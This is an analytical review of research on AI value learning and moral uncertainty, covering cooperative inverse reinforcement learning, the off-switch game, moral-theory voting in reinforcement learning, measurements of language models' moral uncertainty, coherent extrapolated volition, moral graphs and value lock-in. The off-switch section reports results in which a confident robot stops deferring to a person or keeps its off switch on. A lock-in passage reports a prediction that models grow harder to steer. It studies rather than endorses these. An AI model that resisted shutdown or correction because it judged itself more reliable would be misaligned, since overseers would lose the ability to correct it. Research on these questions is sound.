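A robot that buys eggs for a school can also be unsure how to weigh the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 70 families would each gain 1 unit from cheaper eggs from caged hens, and 30 families would each lose 3 because they object to cages. A majority vote favours the caged eggs, but adding up gains and losses favours free-range eggs by 90 to 70. The robot could know exactly what every family wants and still not know which method to use. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the question of who may choose a system's values from that of which values to choose.

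Finally, the robot can be unsure what is right. Both ways of counting the families leave out the hens, except as far as families care about them. The robot could therefore know everyone's wishes, and have a fair way to combine them, without knowing how much a hen's suffering counts. Even if it shopped only for Ruth and knew her mind perfectly, it would know that her credence that animals matter is 10% at thirty and 60% at forty, but not which figure is closer to the truth. A constructivist like Kitcher might say that an ideal conversation would settle the question, but people's conclusions in that conversation may be very different from what they want now.

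Studies of uncertainty in AI systems often leave out moral uncertainty. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested how well language models detect moral values in texts, and separated disagreement among the human labellers from the models' own uncertainty. A model with no uncertainty of its own would still only predict how people label texts.

### Why an uncertain system asks for guidance

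*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the reward set by the person's reward function, which only she knows. The robot tries to satisfy her desires rather than adopt them, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it makes her some. Both do better if the robot asks questions and the person teaches it.

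In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considers only her own two items, she will make two paperclips. The robot will probably infer that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her should therefore sometimes act differently than she would alone.

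Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Its incentive to let her decide is:

Expected value if she decides − the larger of (expected value of acting at once, 0)

Suppose the robot can fill Ruth's freezer with chicken, which is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't.

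| Chance that Ruth wants it | Act at once | Ask, if Ruth never errs | Ask, if Ruth errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If Ruth never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than acting, for the same reason that free evidence is never worse than none in Good's theorem. But the advantage of asking shrinks from 4 to 0 as the robot becomes certain. If Ruth sometimes errs, the robot should stop asking once it is more than 95% confident, because it is then more reliable than she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

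The robot is uncertain only about what Ruth wants. Once it is sure that she wants the chicken, it has no reason to hesitate, even though nobody has worked out whether hens matter morally.

Designers could also make the robot uncertain about what is right, but Ruth's answers would then be less useful. She knows better than anyone what she wants to eat, but she may be only 60% reliable on whether eating it is ethical. If the payoffs in the table depended on whether buying chicken was right, the robot should stop deferring to her once it was more than 60% confident. That would be alarming in a powerful system, because its confidence might be misplaced. People may therefore want a system to defer to them on moral questions even if they are not better judges, for example because they have a right to make their own decisions.

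### Training an agent on several moral theories

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) instead trains agents on several moral theories at once. Each theory scores the agent's actions, and the designer fixes a credence in each theory, based on either their own beliefs or a survey.

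The simplest method is to use expected choiceworthiness as the reward, but this requires a way to compare units of value across moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tested two methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

In *Nash voting*, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions. A separate program for each theory learns to spend the votes to that theory's advantage. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Variance voting rules out tactical voting because each theory's votes are its scores for the actions, rescaled so that every theory's scores have the same variance.

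The agents faced versions of the trolley cases on a small grid. In the basic version, Switch, the agent can divert the trolley from a varying number of people towards one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so doing nothing is the better choice under that theory.

Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each theory had only one decision to influence and used its whole voting budget on it. When the agents faced two trolleys in a row and could not foresee how many people the second would threaten, the number of people at risk made some difference, because a theory could benefit from saving votes for later.

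Under variance voting, the number of people mattered even with one trolley. Variance voting between two options normally favours the more credible theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent may face. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where, by its own standards, more is at stake than usual. Suppose the trolley is equally likely to threaten two people or ten. In a simplified calculation with one decision per trolley, the agent should divert it from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 42%, but from two people only if that credence is above 86%.

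Another version has a compromise option.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with ten people on the track | −10 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, because neither theory ranks that first. Compromises did occur when the programs trained without knowing which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Variance voting produced the compromise easily. If there are always ten people on the track, variance voting favours diverting the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

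Variance voting did worse when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday", which scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose doomsday, but having the option made the agent much more likely to do nothing about the trolley. Doomsday increases the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological scores, so the rescaling shrinks the utilitarian preference for saving ten people. In the simplified calculation, the credence needed to save them rises from 42% to about 78%. Nash voting did not have this problem. Designers could delete the doomsday option because it ranks last under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to do this in more complicated cases.

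These experiments show that programmers can turn rules for moral uncertainty into working software, and that the choice of rule affects what the software does. They are less informative about moral uncertainty in realistic settings, since the designers chose both the scores and the credences. An agent trained this way would ignore hens unless someone had included a theory that gives them moral weight. Training an agent on many different credences lets the designers change its credences later without retraining it, but the agent cannot learn from a moral argument.

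### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credences should change with the situation. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. Many diabetics will need the insulin if the blockade continues, but FROBO has little time or computing power to predict whether it will.

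Suppose FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule to help anyone in immediate danger. Szabo and Modgil multiply the 0.6 by a reliability score of 0.1 for the left-hand room, because utilitarianism relies on a poor prediction there, and leave the 0.4 unchanged. They then rescale the results, 0.06 and 0.4, to sum to 1, giving 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right-hand room stay the same because the benefit of saving the patient is clear.

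FROBO then compares expected choiceworthiness, using a different set of credences for each room. Saving the insulin is worth 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient is worth 0 and 3. The insulin scores 0.13 and the patient 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would have made the same choice with the original credences, which would have given the insulin a score of only 0.6.

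The other example shows that the adjustment can change a decision. In it, FROBO considers utilitarianism and a two-level theory, under which an agent follows rules where there are any and otherwise calculates consequences.

| Room | Utilitarianism | Two-level theory | Adjusted credences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (insulin) | 1 | 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right (patient) | 0 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.87 | 2.61 |

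Both theories prefer the left-hand room, but FROBO goes to the right. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, under which the overall ranking should place one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a class of rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness with these adjustments, can violate this principle.

They do not think this is a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups reverses in the combined data. The University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but most of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. The overall figure was misleading because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This comparison seems to me to count against them, because the departmental figures are the better guide to whether Berkeley treated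 women unfairly. By analogy, FROBO should follow the ranking on which both theories agree.

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, its score for the left-hand room is still 1 higher, so its moral content hasn't changed. But the left-hand room now scores 1 and the right-hand room 0, and FROBO goes left. Expected choiceworthiness normally avoids this problem because it uses the same credences for every option.

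A poor prediction about a blockade is also a reason for empirical uncertainty, not moral uncertainty. If FROBO could predict accurately when the blockade would end, it would have no reason to lower its credence in utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil are right that a robot should not rely heavily on bad predictions, but FROBO could avoid this by keeping its credences in moral theories fixed and estimating the value of the insulin more cautiously.

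### Are shares of the population credences?

In FROBO, Szabo and Modgil set the credence in a moral theory to the proportion of people who favour it, so if half the population prefers a deontological approach, that approach gets a credence of 0.5.

But a split in public opinion is a disagreement between people, and it may not match anyone's uncertainty. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) points out that moral uncertainty concerns competing views held by a single agent. Suppose each of 100 people has a credence of 40% that animal suffering matters greatly. If a survey asks which view they favour, all 100 will say that it doesn't, and the robot will have zero credence that it does. If instead 40 people are certain that it matters greatly and 60 are certain that it doesn't, the robot's credence will be 40%, although nobody is unsure.

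Public opinion can still be evidence about what is right, but how much it should change a system's credences depends on how people formed their opinions and how reliable those people are. The same was true of the philosophers the foundation consulted. A robot that took its credences from a survey of free adults in a slaveholding society would have learned mostly what slaveholders and their neighbours thought.

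A better reason to use population shares is that, when people disagree about what a public robot should do, giving each view influence in proportion to its support may be a fair compromise. This fits Szabo and Modgil's aim of respecting the variety of moral views in a society. Used this way, the shares work as votes. They give the robot a way to handle disagreement, but not an estimate of how likely each theory is to be correct.

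### Measuring uncertainty in language models

Language models such as GPT-4o have no explicit list of moral theories with credences, so researchers have to estimate the models' moral uncertainty from their answers. An early method, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), measures how much a model's choices vary, both when a question is repeated verbatim and when it is reworded.

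In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, using cases that other researchers had given to people. In 14 cases, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the eight models in the comparison did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When they had the option to flip a coin, the models rarely took it, while people did so much more often.

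Choosing to flip a coin is a better measure of moral uncertainty than a split in people's answers, because a group can split 83 to 17 even if each person is certain. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of them coin flips. The models began to choose the coin often, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had not chosen one, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

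Models also seem to match people least where people disagree most. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models gave similar answers to people when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were evenly split, the share of answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed by about 34 percentage points between people and the GPT models. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35% for people's top ten. More capable models may not be closer to people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that the gap between the models' moral values and those of a representative human sample grew with the models' capabilities.

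Models look much less decisive when they can hand a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models handed a person between 68% and 100% of a set of moral dilemmas. This does not contradict the kidney results, because asking a person is different from flipping a coin. Handing over a decision resembles the deference of an uncertain robot in the off-switch game, but a model that hands over nearly every dilemma may only have learned that people should decide such things. Showing that uncertainty was responsible would require evidence that the model hands over hard cases more often than easy ones.

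Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, looked at the probabilities that 32 models assigned to each answer in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. When the researchers randomly disabled parts of the models' internal processing, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences at the higher of two settings. This is weak evidence that the models became uncertain about the right things, because random noise tends to weaken any strong preference, justified or not.

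A model's answers can also vary for morally irrelevant reasons. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that adding emotional but irrelevant pictures or stories could shift models' moral judgements by over 30%, even in clear cases. A model's stated confidence may be no more reliable. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model rated its confidence 8 or 9 even in some answers that never clearly chose an option.

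Researchers can also prompt a model to reason explicitly about moral uncertainty. *MET* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model choose among several approaches, such as committing to one theory, maximising expected value or avoiding the most harmful outcome. But a model could describe any of these approaches correctly without having stable credences to use in them.

A better test would compare a model's stated credences with its advice. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness and treats that possibility as raising the value of animals, it should recommend a vegetarian meal to someone who likes it almost as much as chicken, but it might recommend chicken to someone who would become ill without it. Its credence should stay near 10% if researchers reword the question or add an irrelevant story, but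 change if they give it a good argument. A model that passed would be handling moral uncertainty consistently, but its credence might still be wrong.

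## Can a value-learning system leave room for moral progress?

A model that handled moral uncertainty consistently would still need a source for its credences, and common training methods take them largely from what people think now. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes several of these methods. In the most popular one, companies pay people to compare possible answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses it to compare the answers. In a collective version, members of the public propose the principles and vote on them.

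More data makes such a system a better guide to public opinion, but doesn't correct that opinion. Suppose 90% of people in a country think it is fine to keep hens in cages, and they are wrong. A survey of a hundred people might put the figure at 85% or 95%, while a survey of a million would put it very close to 90%, so the system would copy the mistake more accurately.

A system that can revise its values might correct a mistake in them, but it needs a standard for choosing revisions. If it follows whatever people say later, it will copy changes that come from drift as well as those that come from learning. If its designers write down the standard today, they may build in their own errors. Researchers have proposed standards based on what people would want after ideal reflection, which values people judge wiser, how morality has changed in the past, or how well a system pursues a fixed moral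 goal.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that the first extremely powerful AI system should act on the volition of humankind. To work out that volition, the system would have to predict what people would want under several conditions.

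1. They know more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
2. They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.
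4. They have "grown up farther together", so the prediction includes how they would influence one another.
5. Their wishes agree. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.
6. They would approve of the way the system made these predictions about them.

Yudkowsky wants the system to find present practices that people would come to see as crimes, the way they came to see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages. He complains that people who want to program an AI with a few great moral principles never ask what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones.

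The standard for moral progress here is people's own improved judgment. The system extrapolates only human wishes, so hens count only as much as people with improved judgment would want them to.

A serious objection is that the many ways to improve a person may lead to different results. Two versions of Ruth could both eventually learn every fact about farming, one starting with a year in a shed full of caged hens and the other with a year among families who would lose their farms if people stopped buying eggs. Even after each has had the other's experience, they might disagree about hens, because early experiences can affect how people interpret later ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even the order of two short puzzles influenced the philosophers they tested.

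The philosopher Alex Horne argues that idealising a person produces too many ideal selves to settle what the actual person should do. Ruth could look for a neutral way to choose among them, such as favouring the one with the most information. But a being that knew everything might be so unlike her that she had little reason to trust its tastes. She could choose using her present views, but those are the views she wanted to check. She could also let her ideal self choose, but she would first need to know which ideal self to ask.

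Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's volition is, and "distance" for how hard that volition would be to explain to the person today. When either is large, he wants the system to require much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The system should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them.

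This caution is sensible for irreversible choices. It is less useful for deciding about cages, because a ban would force farmers to change in order to prevent hens from being caged. The caution also deals with uncertainty about the results of one procedure, not with the choice between procedures. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated people rewrite the procedure, but he concedes that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, so the programmers' first choice could determine the outcome.

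Horne considers choosing among the ideal selves democratically or by a method modelled on trusteeship, but concludes that Horne's "actual self" is completely free to choose which ideal self to obey. That may suit a person making her own decisions. But Ruth at thirty could have chosen an ideal self who liked chicken, so her choice would have done little to check her views. And a system that acts for billions of people has no single actual self to consult.

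### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues ask real people to compare values, so they do not have to predict what ideal people would think. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well, not just a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open, which is only a practical requirement, but her wish for somewhere intimate expresses a value.

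They define one value as wiser than another in a particular context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else that matters. They base this definition partly on Taylor's idea that a step from one view to another can be a gain even without an ultimate standard.

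They tested the method on 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
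2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what to consider when answering, and summarised the result on a "values card".
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The values and arrows together form a *moral graph*.
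5. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that counts indirect support. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D.

The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle in the judgments of wisdom. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

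The most interesting result for moral progress concerns the question about abortion. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people's judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. A minority with relevant experience might therefore influence the result without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. But this is one value on one question, and it appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

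The stories are a weakness, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A better test would give half the participants an equally good story in which someone changes in the opposite direction. If most people approved of both changes, the arrows would mainly reflect how well the stories were told.

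The method also produces agreement partly by changing the question. If a participant begins with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they attended to. Two people might then agree that a chatbot should help the girl find someone older and wiser to talk to, while still disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong. Similarly, participants might agree that a chatbot should help Ruth think about what matters to her when she buys eggs. This is good advice for a chatbot, but it leaves open how much a hen's suffering counts.

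Klingefjord and colleagues mention other limits. People in Nigeria or China might not agree as readily as their American sample did, and the graph may be a poor guide in situations where no human has become wise. They also did not yet know whether people would like using a model trained on the graph.

### Extrapolating from history

*ProgressGym* (2024) takes its standard from the history of moral change. It provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 historical language models for testing what it calls "progress alignment". The tasks are to follow values as they change, to predict the next changes, and to manage the influence that people's values and an AI system's values have on each other. It also offers basic methods for other researchers to improve on. These include "lifelong" algorithms, which keep learning as values change, and "extrapolative" algorithms, which try to project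 the changes forward.

This is a useful way to study change, because most training methods ignore time. For example, a researcher could give an algorithm texts written before 1800 and see whether it predicts what people later wrote about slavery. But a correct prediction would show only that the algorithm could predict how beliefs would change. To call it a prediction of moral progress, the researcher must already think the later beliefs were better.

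A trend in moral opinion does not show whether the change is progress. If the share of writers who condemn a practice rises from 20% to 40% and then 60%, a straight line predicts 80% next, whether the practice is duelling or lending at interest. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between 1550 and 1750, so an algorithm trained in 1750 on European texts from those two centuries might have predicted even wider acceptance of slavery. The texts also come mostly from people who could write and publish, so they leave out much of what enslaved people thought.

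*ProgressGym* aims to learn the "mechanics" of moral progress, which is more ambitious than extrapolating a trend in a straight line and would be more useful. For example, an algorithm might learn that better views tend to spread after people hear from those a practice harms, and then look for similar testimony today. However, someone would still have to choose the clear cases of progress for the algorithm to learn from. Old texts also seldom show what changed a particular person's mind, which was Rehren and Blunden's complaint about historical evidence.

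### Better reasoning towards a fixed goal

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define moral progress for a person or machine with limited time and computing power. Such an agent has to decide how many beings and relationships to consider separately, which they call breadth, and how far ahead to trace the consequences, which they call depth. More of one leaves less for the other. They measure the cost of these limits as *regret*:

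Regret = moral value of the best possible action − moral value of the action chosen

An agent makes moral progress if it adopts a strategy with lower expected regret on the same budget.

In their example, a website has two extremist users, two moderates and one user who connects them. Its planner can punish the extremists alone or the connector as well. Punishment quickly reduces polarisation but causes resentment, which spreads slowly, especially from the connector. The scores are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement, so a score closer to zero is better.

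| Steps the planner looks ahead | Punish the extremists | Punish the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead punishes all three users and has a regret of about 0.32. One that looks ten steps ahead makes the better choice. But if the planner treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it can't punish the extremists alone, so it has the same regret however far ahead it looks. The planner would make progress by using its computing power on the distinctions and consequences that matter most.

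This definition is precise because it assumes that the true moral value of every outcome is fixed. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values. They list learning what contributes to welfare as a possible source of progress, but assume that the planner already knows this, which is what Ruth is uncertain about. If a planner's measure of value leaves out hens, the planner could reduce its regret every year by finding cheaper and crueller ways to produce eggs.

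One could extend the definition by calculating regret under several moral theories and weighting each result by one's credence in that theory. This would be a version of expected progress, and it would also need an exchange rate between theories. Even without that extension, the framework explains some real moral failures, since people with the same values may disagree because one has thought further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues infer that designers should not simply train AI systems to imitate human judgments, which reflect human limits. Those limits are a good reason to want better reasoning from a machine, but designers would still have to decide what it should reason about.

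Suppose a supermarket's ordering system buys eggs from caged hens because most customers do. The four standards would lead it to stop buying them in different circumstances.

| Standard | The system would stop buying the eggs if | What designers must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | People would oppose cages after ideal reflection | How to idealise people |
| Moral graph | People judged values that count against cages to be wiser | Who takes part and which stories they read |
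| Extrapolation from history | Past changes pointed towards opposition to cages | Whose texts to use and which changes were progress |
| Lower regret | Its measure of value included hens and it traced the harm to them | What the measure includes |

The moral graph requires the least of its designers, because participants compare only two values at a time. It is also the only one of the four with results from a sizeable group of real people. But it is unlikely to arrive at values much better than its participants' own. Coherent extrapolated volition could in principle reveal a moral error that nobody alive has noticed, but nobody knows how to carry it out.

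### When people and models learn from each other

A widely used system can also change the opinions it learns from. Some people who read a model's answers adopt its views, and developers may then train a later model on what those people write. If this loop makes a set of values very hard to revise, those values are subject to *lock-in*. *ProgressGym* warns that AI systems could lock in mistaken moral beliefs by reinforcing prevailing ones.

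*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) includes a mathematical model of such a loop, in which people and an AI system estimate an unknown quantity and partly trust one another's estimates. The critical point is:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

*N* is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the left-hand side. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every simulation ended with the group settled on a false value.

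A simpler loop helps explain why a small difference matters so much. Suppose the same piece of evidence comes back each round, and everyone mistakes it for new evidence with 0.9 times its previous weight. Its total weight approaches ten times what it should be. If it comes back with 1.1 times its previous weight, the total grows without limit, and an early error can overwhelm everything the group learns later. Ruth made a mild version of this mistake when she counted three friends' reports of one documentary as independent.

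The formula also implies that many users can make up for low trust. With a million and one agents, the loop reaches the critical point if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.001. This alarming result depends on how the model represents trust. Real people have other sources of information, and developers can give less weight to opinions that repeat what an AI system told its users. The simulation shows that a feedback loop could cause lock-in, but it doesn't show that trust in today's systems is high enough for that. It also has a correct answer built in, whereas people who disagree about hens can't check which group has settled on a false value.

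*The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes using a loss of diversity in a group's views as an observable sign of lock-in. This is a reasonable warning sign, but views also become less diverse when people learn. Far fewer people defend slavery than in 1800, and we should not want that diversity back. To distinguish lock-in from learning, researchers would need to know whether people who had never used an AI model were reaching the same view, and whether those who held it would still respond to a good objection.

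A model's values might also become harder to change. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as models become more competent and more aware of their situation, developers will find them harder to steer. It also predicts that this will begin with a rapid reorganisation within the model, and that reversing the model's settled preferences will then increasingly damage its other abilities. The paper proposes tests of these predictions but does not report results. If the predictions are right, developers would do better to correct a model's values early, when they may know least about which values need correcting.

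### Openness and manipulation

A value-learning system that is easy to revise could also be easy to manipulate. An egg company could flood it with clever arguments for keeping hens in cages, and a government could do the same with arguments for obedience. The value of openness to revision depends on how well people can tell manipulation from real improvements.

Suppose 70% of the changes people propose to a system's values would be improvements worth 10 units each, and the other 30% come from manipulation or drift and would do 40 units of harm each.

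| Policy | Improvements accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every change | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Accept every change | 100% | 100% | −5 |
| Use good reviewers | 80% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Use reviewers who share the system's errors | 10% | 20% | −1.7 |

Good reviewers make openness to change worthwhile, but reviewers with the same blind spots as the system are worse than none, because they stop some manipulation and nearly all the progress. Refusing every change scores zero, which means only that things stay as they are. But if Williams is right that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it, a system that never changes may help to continue it.

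Being able to undo changes helps even more. If people could reverse the harmful ones soon enough to reduce the damage from 40 to 10, accepting every proposal would be worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, more than the good reviewers achieved when changes were permanent. With both good reviewers and reversible changes, the average would be 5. The figures are invented, but they suggest that designers should worry at least as much about whether a revision can be undone as about who approves it.

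Safeguards against bad changes can also make the designers' mistakes harder to correct. Yudkowsky first proposed requiring broad agreement before the system takes positive action. Before he published the essay, he began to worry that this rule would make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design. If people have to compromise on every change to the rules, they may never agree to drop the rule that requires compromise.

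The moral graph study gives only limited evidence that the method resists manipulation. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the interview could move people beyond slogans without making them feel misrepresented. But Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that this works with well-meaning participants, and someone paid to promote cages could invent a sincere-sounding story.

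Designers could make manipulation harder by testing whether a model changes its views in response to good arguments but not to flattery, threats or repetition. Researchers could start with settled moral questions, for example by giving a model equally well-written arguments for and against slavery and checking which ones change its views. A model could pass and still reason badly about unsettled questions, such as how to treat hens, but failing would be a strong reason not to let it revise its values.

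Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a much more intelligent system could add new values to a moral graph and let people check the steps. They point out that participants accepted others' judgments that some values were wiser than their own. This is encouraging, but those values came from fellow participants, and people may find it much harder to judge a moral argument from a system that reasons far better than they do. They may miss real progress if they reject whatever they can't follow, but accepting it because the system is usually right would mean they were no longer checking the steps.

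A more cautious design would let a system revise its opinions more freely than its actions. Ruth's shopping robot could raise its credence that hens matter from 10% to 60%, explain why, and still let her decide which eggs to buy. She could ignore the robot if it was mistaken, but she could also ignore it if it was right, and then more hens would suffer. The design also works only while Ruth has other ways to form a view about hens. If she, her friends and her newspaper all get their arguments from the same model, her agreement with the robot is hardly independent confirmation.
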